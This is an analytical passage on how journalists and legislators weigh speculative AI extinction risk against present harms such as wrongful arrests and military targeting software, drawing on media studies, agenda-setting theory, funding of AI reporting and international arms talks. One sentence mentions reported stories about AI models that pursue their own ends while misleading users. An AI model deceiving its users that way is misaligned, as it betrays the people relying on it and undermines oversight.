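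In the hand coding, progress was the most common of the six frames, at 35.5% of interpretations. It covered AI's practical benefits and concrete dangers such as misuse, but mostly the benefits. Scientific and technical uncertainty came second at 16%, and ethics was the rarest. The "boon and bane" frame combined euphoria and extinction, so its overall share doesn't measure coverage of existential risk alone.

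*Disappointment or hype?* found that an article's tone was closely related to the choice of sources. It covered 208 articles published in the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Of these, 155 cited someone from a company, 35 cited a politician or official, and eight cited an activist. When reporters cited only people with a stake in the product under discussion, including university researchers who were building it, 71% of the articles were mainly positive, compared with 12% when they cited no one with a stake. The study also found that coverage was cautious and that 90% of it focused on the present, but this describes only the period before the alarm of 2023.

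Different sources would not necessarily have changed the tone by that much. A reporter assigned to a product launch will call the company, and a reporter who already suspects discrimination will call an activist, so the subject may determine both the sources and the tone. About a fifth of the articles that cited only invested people still emphasised drawbacks, and in those the journalists voiced their own doubts. This was much more common at the New York Times than at the Wall Street Journal.

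### What reporters say about their choices

For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese journalists between February and September 2024. Only two of them mainly covered technology. The interviewees said that events such as summits, product launches, new regulations and cases of misuse drove AI reporting, and they seldom pursued AI for its own sake. One said that experts at the same forum might disagree about whether AI was a threat, and that an outlet unable to tell who was right might leave some of them out, especially if a view seemed too radical.

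That practice would tend to keep extinction out of the news, and would also keep out a correct warning that sounded extreme. But some of these choices have political reasons, and an editor in London is under different pressures. Kuai's interviewees described AI stories as part of their political assignments and spoke of presenting problems constructively, in line with national strategy.

A larger survey comes from the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds and trains journalists who investigate AI. *From Hype to Reality* (Fermiano and Goerg, 2025) reports answers given in mid-2024 by 90 journalists in 32 countries, half of whom had never written about AI. When asked which AI topics the media reported most, 68% named disinformation, 51% industry breakthroughs, 39% bias and 9% AI warfare. Existential risk was not among the ten topics in the results, so they don't show whether the journalists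 thought it overshadowed the others. The answers are volunteers' impressions of the media in general, and they predate the war in Iran by more than a year.

The journalists' answers about obstacles are more useful, because they know these first-hand. The most common barrier to in-depth reporting was a lack of training in how to investigate AI, named by 53%, followed by a poor understanding of basic AI concepts, at 51%. Another 39% cited a lack of awareness or support in newsrooms, and 34% had trouble getting data or sources. Only 18% blamed too much hype. If the journalists are right, persuading editors to care less about superintelligence would not by itself produce many investigations of AI already in use.

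Fermiano and Goerg also interviewed 12 experts, several of whom worked on digital rights, and some thought that existential risk overshadowed bias, privacy and labour. Many of the 25 scholars in Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, thought so too. They said in 2020 that stories about everyday uses of AI lose out because they are less sensational and attract less advertising. Neither group consists mainly of people who choose stories for a living, so their views are good evidence of how specialists see the coverage but weaker evidence of what editors were thinking.

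None of these studies includes defence reporters' own accounts of how they choose AI stories. The following discussion of military coverage is therefore based on published articles and ordinary newsroom working conditions.

### What a story costs

When the head of an AI company says publicly that AI might kill everyone, a reporter can publish the remark within the hour. The speaker is famous and on the record, and the reporter has to confirm that he said it but not that he is right. One of Fermiano and Goerg's experts compared such statements to "throwing a big rock into the lake", because they make a lot of ripples and are easy to report.

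An investigation of targeting software involves much more work:

1. The reporter finds people who have used the system and will risk their careers, or prison, by talking about it.
2. The reporter checks each account against the others, and against documents if there are any, without giving away who the sources are.
3. If the story is about a particular strike, someone has to establish who was killed and whether software had any part in choosing the target.
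4. The army and the company get a chance to reply, and lawyers check the article for libel and for secrets that could be a crime to publish.

Any of these steps can fail after months of work. The Lavender investigation completed them using anonymous intelligence officers as sources, and the Israeli army still disputed its findings.

Two reporters who spend four months on such an investigation, working 20 eight-hour days a month, put in 1,280 hours. In that time, the newsroom could have produced 320 short articles about executives' warnings, if each took four hours. An editor might value the investigation a hundred times as highly as one of those articles and still find it hard to justify, particularly when it may never be publishable.

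Stories about future AI risks take little work to report, which seems to explain the complaint about how much coverage they get, but other kinds of stories are easy to report too. The easiest is a rewritten press release. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) connects uncritical coverage to reporters who are short of time and rely on material from public relations agencies. Some present harms are also easy to cover. When a man sues the police over a wrongful arrest, reporters can name him, photograph him and draw on court papers. If reporters favor stories that take little work, they should cover product launches often, warnings and lawsuits fairly often, and secret systems rarely. This explains the lack of stories about military AI better than it explains any general preference for the future.

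How hard information is to get also affects what reporters include in military stories. The Pentagon volunteered a count of the targets struck with Maven's help, but not an error rate. Reporters can therefore quote the government when they write about speed, but they usually have to find a source inside it to write about mistakes.

### Technology desks and defence desks

Most large newsrooms divide reporters into beats, and targeting software falls between technology and defence. A technology reporter knows people at OpenAI and Google and may understand how a model classifies images, but may have no source in a targeting cell. A defence reporter knows officers and officials and may have that source, but may not know what to ask about the model.

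The best-known cases suggest that an outlet's specialism matters. Gizmodo, a technology site, broke the story of Google's work on Maven, and the argument that followed was about what a technology company should do. After the Minab strike, Defense One, which specialises in military affairs, challenged a local news site's account of Claude's role. Getting the story right required knowledge of both technology and military affairs.

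Technology coverage also tends to focus on the companies reporters know best. An analysis in Tech Policy Press found that the New York Times wrote about AI mainly in terms of the commercial industry. Even its glossary of AI terms was presented as a guide to understanding ChatGPT. Readers who learn what AI is from chatbots may not realise that it also includes software that draws boxes around vehicles in drone footage.

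The division between desks may be weakening. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PEN America that the technology beat had widened from companies' plans to their effects on politics and public information. Garance Burke, who wrote the Associated Press's guidance on covering AI, said in the Reuters Institute's *Focus on the humans, not the robots* that AI was becoming a regular part of reporting across beats. That should help military coverage, although defence reporters who understand AI better will still lack access to classified target lists.

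### Who pays for AI journalism

Outside money can pay for slow reporting that newsrooms cannot afford. It may also let funders influence which risks reporters study, and both sides of the argument about AI have been spending money.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit that trains reporters for three months and then places them in newsrooms for nine, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Past hosts include Time, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in funding for the center since 2022. Of that, 89% came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned about severe risks from AI and formerly called Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, gave $150,000, or about 0.6%.

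In October 2026 the Tarbell Center pledged to spend a further $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The money can go to new reporting teams and investigative work (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*), so it could in principle fund an investigation of targeting software. The first grant instead gave NPR $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by two well-known technology journalists, and NPR is to receive another $250,000 separately (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

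In 2025, OpenAI complained to NBC News that the Future of Life Institute was both a subject of a Tarbell fellow's story and a funder of the Tarbell center. The fellow had reported that OpenAI made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. NBC added a disclosure. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tani (2025) reported that OpenAI was frustrated with the funding, not the reporting. The center's director, Cillian Crosson, said that a strict firewall separated donors from fellows and accused OpenAI of avoiding the facts in the story. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in decisions about coverage. Tani thought fellows had produced real scoops, some of them positive about AI, but advised editors to think carefully about reporters whose pay comes from an organisation with a point of view.

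The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a hostile article, mentions fellows' stories about cheating with AI, bigotry in models, the energy that data centres use, and models that pursue their own ends while misleading users. Most of these are present harms, whereas one would expect many stories about extinction if donors who fear it were steering the fellows. However, the list is a critic's selection, not a count, and it is compatible with a bias towards bad news about AI companies. A researcher could look for an effect by comparing fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same desk, before and after the fellows arrived.

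OpenAI also funds journalism. By October 2026 it had given American newsrooms $25 million in cash, making it the industry's leading corporate supporter, according to Tofel (2026) in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*. That is nearly as much as the Tarbell Center has received in total. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes one part of OpenAI's funding, which provides local news with $5 million and a further $3 million in technical credits over two years. OpenAI's head of intellectual property said that such partnerships show the technology can benefit society.

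Much of this money helps newsrooms use AI, while the Tarbell Center pays for reporting on AI. A newsroom that relies on a company's software may hesitate to investigate that company. Tofel, a former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica who has advised two of the organisations that distribute OpenAI's money, thinks OpenAI is buying publicity and perhaps hoping to weaken regulation. He trusts editors to stay independent but wants anyone who takes the money to spend a comparable amount on holding AI companies to account. Ben Werdmuller, who was ProPublica's senior director of technology when it joined one of these programmes, wrote in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (2026) that he never felt any need to abandon the newsroom's caution about AI. His account is reassuring about how ProPublica used AI, but it is weaker evidence of which AI stories a smaller newsroom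 might avoid.

### Is AI coverage alarmist?

Nielsen reports that computer scientists complain in private that journalists are relentlessly negative about AI and obsessed with killer robots. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who criticizes what she calls the "AI panic", says journalists draw attention away from discrimination and environmental damage by putting claims about extinction first.

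However, Nielsen cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, which found that coverage as a whole was largely positive about AI and focused on economics. *Disappointment or hype?* found that articles about the future were more favourable than those about the present, and that only a few mentioned an existential threat to humanity. Most of this evidence is from before 2023, so it doesn't refute the complaint about that spring's headlines, but it does make it unlikely that journalists have a lasting preference for stories about doom.

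Coverage can also help the industry without praising it. In the University of Manchester's account of research on three newspapers from 2020 to 2023, researcher João Magalhães says that journalists presented AI as inevitable, though they did not simply hype it. He thinks this served large technology companies because it left little space for people who wanted to stop or reverse the spread of AI. An article that describes AI as both unstoppable and as dangerous as nuclear weapons gives readers no reason to think that anyone could refuse it.

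Both charges can be true of the same sentence. A chief executive's warning of extinction counts as bad news in a study of tone and as another industry quotation in a study of sources. Business was not the main source of apocalyptic talk in the articles that Zai and colleagues coded by hand, although critics who believe that companies use such warnings as marketing would expect it to be. Politicians and business people were the most euphoric speakers, while campaigners, ordinary citizens and experts from outside science were more apocalyptic than euphoric. But the sample ends six months before the extinction statement, and executives may well account for more of the alarm since then.

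## How legislators choose what to examine

Publicity can bring a subject to a legislator's notice, but it does not oblige anyone to hold a hearing. Members of Congress sit on several committees, rely on small staffs and usually get about five minutes to question a panel of witnesses. Political scientists developed theories of how problems compete for legislators' time long before AI became one of those problems. The theories apply differently to a possible future loss of control over AI than to a targeting system already in use, such as Maven.

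### When a problem meets a proposal

John Kingdon based his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He thought that three processes, which he called streams, run mostly independently. In one, people come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. In another, specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years, and drop those that are impractical or offend common values. In the third, elections, interest groups and the public mood change what politicians are willing to consider. An issue reaches the agenda when somebody connects a problem to a ready proposal at a favourable political moment.

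Loss of control over AI has not caused a disaster that would draw legislators' attention, so expert warnings have to draw it instead. They did so for a while in May 2023, when millions of people had tried ChatGPT, Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate, and senators of both parties were interested. Despite this attention, Congress never created the agency.

For targeting software, the school strike in Minab was the disaster and the annual defence act provides a regular political opening, but the proposal was the weakest element. Twelve days after the strike, Senator Adam Schiff was drafting legislation on AI in surveillance and warfare, according to The Hill's *Schiff steps into AI guardrail fight* (2026). He was responding to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had little to do with the failures reported at Minab. This fits Kingdon's view that people often hold on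 to a favourite proposal until a problem comes along that they can attach it to.

### Long neglect and sudden attention

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who built the database of congressional hearings used by the Comparative Agendas Project, explained in 1993 why attention often comes in bursts. Small groups of committee members, officials and interested companies handle most subjects. Members of each group tend to share a favourable view of their subject, and little changes for years. When outsiders spread a less favourable view and another committee or a court takes up the matter, policy can change quickly.

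Their best-known case is nuclear power. In the 1950s a single federal commission and a friendly congressional committee promoted it as cheap and clean. Critics later took their safety worries to other committees, the courts and the states, and the arrangement collapsed.

Military AI today looks a lot like nuclear power in the 1950s. The armed services committees, the Pentagon and its contractors mostly discuss AI as a source of speed. The Google protest in 2018 and the Lantos commission's hearing in September 2026 both came from outside that group. But the armed services committees still control the defence act, so a less favourable view of military AI could spread widely without changing the act.

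No such group dominated debate about losing control of AI in 2023, which may be why attention to it rose so fast and the mood then changed. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts the first "Oversight of AI" hearing in May 2023 with a Senate hearing almost exactly two years later, and calls the earlier debate "far more fear-based". R Street favours limited government and would welcome the change, so the phrase is loaded. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, though, a single year's measure of the policy agenda is likely to capture either a burst or a lull in attention.

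### Who can raise the alarm

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz defended Congress in 1984 against the charge that it neglected oversight, arguing that its members may instead have been waiting for complaints. They distinguished police patrols, in which a committee examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, from fire alarms, in which Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to find out what an agency is doing and to complain. They argued that members prefer fire alarms because a patrol takes up time on matters that may not bother any voter, while a member who answers a complaint earns gratitude.

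Oversight that relies on complaints works only if the people harmed can get their complaints to legislators, as Robert Williams did. Detroit police wrongly arrested him in 2020 after face recognition software matched him to a shoplifter. He learned that software was involved, got help from civil liberties lawyers, sued, and in 2021 testified before a House subcommittee.

Barakat, who lost an arm in the 2019 strike in Syria, would have found it much harder to make the same kind of complaint. He would have needed to know that Maven had detected the vehicle, which became public more than six years later. He has no representative in Congress. American courts rarely hear claims by foreigners injured in combat, and the main American law on compensating foreign civilians for damage by the armed forces excludes combat. The military can make condolence payments but does not have to.

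Human rights groups, reporters, dissenting officers, and a few members of Congress, such as Sara Jacobs and Jason Crow, therefore have to complain on behalf of foreign civilians. They have limited budgets and usually can't tell which strikes involved AI. They are also much more likely to hear of a strike that kills more than a hundred people at a school than of one that kills two men on a road. A system that made many small mistakes could escape notice for longer than one that contributed to a single large mistake.

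Nobody can yet complain of being harmed by a future loss of control over AI. But the people who fear it are often voters, and some of them are famous or run companies that senators want to hear from. Under McCubbins and Schwartz's account, legislators would examine wrongful arrests and deepfakes before either loss of control or harm to foreign civilians in war, because wrongful arrests and deepfakes have victims at home. The account explains the neglect of foreign civilians well, but it gives little reason to expect legislators to favor future risks over present harms in general.

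Routine oversight matters more when legislators can't rely on complaints to alert them to problems. Congress could require regular reports on mistaken targets, as it already does on many other military subjects, but the AI provisions in AGORA's count mostly concern what the technology can do for the armed forces.

### An experiment with 7,300 emails

Theories fitted to past cases can explain almost anything after the fact. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran an experiment instead. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed nearly all American state legislative offices, more than 7,300 in total. The emails offered information about AI and invited legislators to a webinar that December.

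Each office received one of six messages at random. Each message paired one of two themes, technological competition or ethics, with a story, expert information and a fact sheet, or background on the think tank, which served as the control. Story topics included the growing rivalry between the United States and China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, according to *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

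Compared with a plain control message, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain message, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Offices responded to messages about ethics as readily as to messages about competition, whichever party the legislator belonged to. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

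The result suggests that legislators are interested in present harms, even if news editors tire of them. But none of the described messages was about extinction or software that proposes targets, so the experiment can't show which of those would have attracted more clicks. It also took place a year before ChatGPT, and a state legislator who received the same email today would probably have many others like it.

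A click reveals little about a legislator's views. An aide may open a fact sheet out of curiosity, and the legislator may never hear of it. Stories can even reduce support for a cause. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) reports that narrative messages reduced state legislators' support for childcare policies. A legislator who clicks on a story about a wrongful arrest might still vote against limits on face recognition.

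What legislators examine also depends on where they come from. *Bottom Up?* uses machine learning to sort more than 122 million Twitter messages that state and national actors sent in 2018 and 2021. State legislators responded to national debates, but also to local concerns and regional media. Members of Congress are probably similar. Targeting software has few victims in Ohio or Texas but may bring jobs there. At the House hearing in May 2026, several members asked about innovation offices in their own states.

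### Early agendas in Washington and Sweden

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined what the American government paid attention to before the dispute of 2023. The study covers 63 AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020, mostly from executive agencies. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and statistics they mentioned.

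Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59. But innovation was the most frequent of the three themes in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. Ethics tended to appear in introductions and mission statements, and less in specific proposals. Agencies often valued ethics as a way to build trust in AI so that more people would use it.

The events the documents cited were even more lopsided. Schiff classed nearly 96% of them as "traditional", a label that includes technical advances, adoption by industry and military rivalry. Only ten documents mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Wrongful arrests and biased hiring software hardly appeared, although they had been in the news for years by then.

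Warnings from people like Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared either. If fear of superintelligence had pushed present harms off the agenda in those years, it should have shown up in these documents, but they were mostly about economic growth and competition with other countries. Leach later found the same pattern in Senate testimony, where the speculation was mostly hopeful.

Schiff uses Kingdon's theory to suggest why some ethical problems did better than others. Privacy seems to have technical remedies, so proposals are easier to write. Reducing inequality would require larger changes that many American officials would oppose. This explanation is plausible, but documents alone can't confirm it. Only one person did the labelling, so there is also no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed.

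The study is a poor guide to harm from military AI, because it groups security and military matters with economic ones as "traditional". Schiff did find, however, that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were unusually active in setting out ethical concerns. An Air Force document warned that AI "is not the solution to every problem". Such statements may not have changed any system.

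The public may have had little influence on these priorities. *Is technology governance changing* (2024), a later study of how attention to AI spreads, found that the public had influence only when it discussed AI's economic side, and that public discussion of ethics had no special effect.

In Sweden, academics seem to have been more prominent than politicians. *Setting the AI Agenda* searched leading newspapers for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between January 2000 and October 2023. It found 318 and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from nongovernmental organisations 10. Academics and people from companies co-wrote the other four.

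Three coders read the pieces and recorded whether each piece's main argument concerned a long-term (hypothetical or existential) risk, a short-term risk or no risk. They put 11 pieces in the long-term group, 31 in the short-term group and 32 in neither. No politician wrote about long-term risk, and most pieces by politicians did not argue about risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces, and no computer scientist wrote any of them.

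The numbers are small and slightly unreliable. The published table lists 14 pieces by politicians but shows classifications for only 12, and the columns for three other groups don't add up either. One of the researchers had also taken a side by co-writing a piece whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", although another coder classified that piece.

A larger doubt is whether opinion pages reflect what politicians were doing about AI. Professors have to persuade an editor to reach the public, while a minister can call a press conference or introduce a bill. Politicians may have written little because they were busy elsewhere, or because the main decisions about AI were being made in Brussels. The study supports the claim that academics led the argument in Swedish newspapers, but it doesn't show that they guided the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament.

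### Committees, clearances and staff

Legislators interested in a subject still need a committee with jurisdiction over it. In Congress, several committees can have jurisdiction over the same language model. The judiciary committees might ask about copyright, the commerce committees about consumers, and the armed services committees about its use in Maven. Members who care most about civilians abroad may sit on a foreign affairs committee, which does not write the defence act.

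The Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organised in 2023, were meant to get around these divisions. Of the nine forums, one covered "doomsday scenarios" and another covered national security, in separate meetings on the same day in December. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI report meets mostly disappointment, condemnation*, the resulting plan disappointed most civil society groups, and civil rights advocates accused its writers of appearing to cater to large technology companies and defence priorities. Their criticism focused on these interests more than on existential risk.

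Classification is a different kind of barrier. Members of the armed services committees can ask for a secret briefing on how often Maven is wrong. But many of the aides who normally prepare their questions lack the clearance to attend, and a member who learns the answer can't repeat it at a public hearing and gets no credit from voters for having asked. McCubbins and Schwartz's reasoning suggests that members will therefore ask less often, but outsiders can't check this because the public record omits these briefings.

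Committee chairs choose most witnesses, and the minority party usually gets to pick a few. Their choices determine which questions can be answered at a hearing. When Jacobs asked in May why there was no directive for AI in operational decisions, Cameron Stanley referred her to the Pentagon's policy office, which had no witness there.

Staff expertise affects whether members know what to ask. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has relied heavily on outsiders since. *Agenda Influence Under Information Asymmetry* (2026) argues that an agency's influence over the legislative agenda depends on the gap in capacity between the agency and the committee that oversees it. That gap is very wide on AI targeting. The Pentagon has the software, the strike records and the people who use both, while a committee may have one aide who understands how an image classifier fails.

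Better briefings could influence legislators. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), a dissertation on how legislators learn about proposals, examines staff briefings, group discussions and cues from colleagues as causes of the positions legislators take. Taking a position goes further than clicking on a link. Whoever pays for the staff or writes the briefing may therefore have some power over the outcome.

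### Rules that leave out military AI

Some of the main international efforts to govern AI exclude military use. The clearest case is the European Union's AI Act. Its *Article 2* exempts systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed many other parts of the act in July 2026 but left the exemption in place.

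The EU AI Act excludes military AI for two official reasons, given in *Recital 24*: national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. Both are reasons for someone else to regulate military AI, and neither implies that it is less dangerous than a hiring program.

The recital also covers software with several uses. If a company sells image recognition only to armies, to find vehicles in drone footage, the act does not apply. If a police force later uses the program to look for suspects, the act applies to that use, and the police must make sure the program complies. If the company sells it to both armies and police forces from the beginning, the company has to comply, though the armies' own use stays exempt. An army's use of a civilian product to choose targets is also exempt.

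Other agreements have similar limits. In 2024, the Council of Europe's convention on AI left out national defence, and the United Nations General Assembly limited its first resolution on safe AI to the "non-military domain".

Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was narrow for another reason. In its *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the UK government defined the scope by what systems could do, focusing on "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that people were calling for a broader scope weeks before the event. A program trained only to find trucks in aerial images is not a general-purpose model, so the definition left out most targeting software of the time, whoever was using it.

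Armed forces were not a main concern in the discussion of misuse either. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* describes the first group of risks at the summit as misuse "primarily among non-state actors", with biological weapons a particular worry. Delegates may have heard little during the two days at Bletchley about how governments were already using AI.

This is probably the best evidence for the complaint that officials focus more on future systems than on military systems already in use. But the division between frontier models and military software ended about a year after the summit, when Claude became part of Maven. Governments that discuss the safety of frontier models must now either discuss targeting or deliberately leave it out.

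### The weapons talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, is the most prominent forum for the excluded subject. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands, which chaired the group, produced a draft and kept revising it. In September 2025, Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries supported using it.

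The November 2026 conference had to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty on AI weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft binding protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days a year, with a draft protocol by 2028. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution, which Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for controls.

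The conference ended on November 21 and agreed to less than either proposal called for. The experts have until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

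Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That is defensible, since the experts have moved from formulating elements of an instrument to drafting one. But the new mandate leaves the instrument's nature as open as the old one did, and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the head of the United Nations disarmament office called the result a significant achievement and also a glass half full or half empty.

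This result came from a voting rule combined with the interests of countries that are developing the weapons, not from a lack of attention. Diplomats have discussed the subject for more than a decade, and the secretary-general and the pope have both pressed for action.

The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, so even a binding treaty might not cover Maven or Lavender, which only propose targets to an officer. Such software is also outside the AI Act when only armies use it, and it was mostly outside the scope of the Bletchley summit. A series of government summits on the responsible use of military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023, does cover it but produces only voluntary commitments.

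### Access and influence

Critics on both sides of the AI dispute say their opponents have captured the legislators. They usually cite meetings, testimony or donations, which prove access, meaning that someone got a chance to make a case. Influence is much harder to show, because it requires evidence that legislators did something they would not have done otherwise.

Altman's testimony shows that a warm reception in Congress doesn't always lead to legislation. He received an unusually warm one in May 2023, when he asked for a licensing agency, but Congress didn't create it. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release new models would be disastrous. Congress has imposed no such requirement, but this is weak evidence of his influence because it didn't impose one when he was in favour either.

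The drafting of bills gives better evidence of influence. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico that software lobbyists were helping to shape California's main AI bill, and that lobbyists were in frequent contact with the Connecticut senator preparing a major bill there. A clause in a lobbyist's email that matched one in the final law would be fairly strong evidence of influence, though the legislator might have wanted the clause anyway.

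Legislators also organise against such pressure. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that Democratic state lawmakers share bill language and compare notes on industry lobbying in a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators". Axios also reported that political committees favouring lighter AI regulation were spending record amounts against state candidates who wanted tougher rules. The best known of these committees, Leading the Future, raised about $125 million in 2025, with backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It says it wants one national framework instead of differing state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

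Such spending could work without winning any elections, if other candidates see it and decide not to introduce their bills. A study of votes would miss this effect. Much of the money is spent opposing rules for the most advanced models, the same rules that people worried about catastrophe tend to want. This does not fit the theory that the industry encourages talk of catastrophe to avoid regulation.

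People worried about existential risk from AI have also paid for access to legislators. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Critics feared that the fellows would steer legislators towards existential risk and away from present harms. Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan and says it takes no policy positions. Congress lacks technical staff, and a fellow who can explain how a model works may be as useful to a member worried about wrongful arrests as to one worried about existential risk.

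Nonprofits can also get access more cheaply. CivAI, a safety group, has demonstrated AI's dangers to a multistate working group of lawmakers and to staff of the federal standards agency, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. CivAI also testified before a Texas House committee. Again, a list of audiences is evidence only of access.

In the email experiment, Schiff and Schiff could attribute the extra clicks to their messages because they assigned the messages to offices at random. A similar design could improve the evidence on fellowships. If more congressional offices wanted a fellow than a programme could supply, the programme could choose among them by lottery. Researchers could then compare the questions that members with and without fellows asked at hearings over the next two years.

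## Whether concern about future risks crowds out present harms

Critics who call a congressional hearing on superintelligence a distraction are claiming that present harms would have received more attention without it. They might be right about one kind of attention and wrong about another. Future risks may compete with present harms for public concern, if a voter who reads about extinction worries less about biased hiring software. They may compete for space on an agenda, if a newspaper drops a report on that software to make room for a warning about extinction. They may also compete for money or laws, if a foundation moves a grant or a committee drafts a bill on superintelligence instead of one on face recognition.

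Voters may stay just as worried about a present harm after a newspaper drops a report on it, and legislators may regulate hiring software that few people have read about. So evidence on whether future risks crowd out present harms in news coverage, public concern or lawmaking doesn't settle whether they do in the other two. Hanna and Bender complained mainly about regulators' attention, but the experiments so far have mostly measured ordinary people's concern.

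### When one issue gains what another loses

Jian-Hua Zhu argued in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992) that agendas are zero-sum, meaning that an issue can rise only if others fall. The argument starts from limits on space. An American network's evening news had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the New York Times held about eight. People named no more than four or five important issues on average, even when surveys let them name as many as they liked.

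Zhu turned this into a model. With a single rival issue, it is:

change in P = (b × M × Q) − (c × N × P)

P is the share of the public that names an issue as the country's most important problem, and Q is the share that names a rival issue. M and N are the amounts of recent coverage of the issue and the rival, and b and c measure how strongly coverage affects which issue people name. The first product is the number of people who switch from the rival to the issue, and the second is the number who switch the other way.

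Suppose 20% of people name biased software, 10% name extinction, and b and c are both 0.01. In a week with five stories on bias and 20 on extinction, bias gains 0.01 × 5 × 10, or 0.5 percentage points, and loses 0.01 × 20 × 20, or 4 points. The share naming bias falls from 20% to 16.5%.

Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of polls and news from June 1990 to April 1991, when the leading issues were the federal deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. The deficit and the war drew concern away from each other, but coverage of either one made people more concerned about the recession, apparently because reporters kept discussing what the war or the deficit would do to the economy. Zhu counted four of the six effects of one issue on another as competition, though two of those four were not statistically significant.

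Some of the competition also comes from how the polls are designed. If people may name only one most important problem, they can choose extinction only by leaving out other problems, however much those still worry them.

A longer series of polls gives the theory more support. In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) used Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues mostly competed for the American public's attention. Issues involving materialist values (usually economic and physical security) were more likely to compete, while those involving postmaterialist values, such as self-expression, were more likely to gain attention together. Job losses probably belong in the first group and privacy in the second, so warnings about extinction might affect attention to them differently.

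The zero-sum theory should therefore hold best where space is fixed and editors treat the issues as separate subjects, as on a front page. It should hold less well on a news website, which can add pages, or when an article on superintelligence also explains how present systems fail. In that case present harms could gain from coverage of superintelligence, as the recession gained from coverage of another issue in 1990.

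### Worry can last while attention falls

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers see how a sudden new threat affects concern about an older one. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people considered climate change as serious as before, and the drop on the fourth was tiny. But the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the months after it began.

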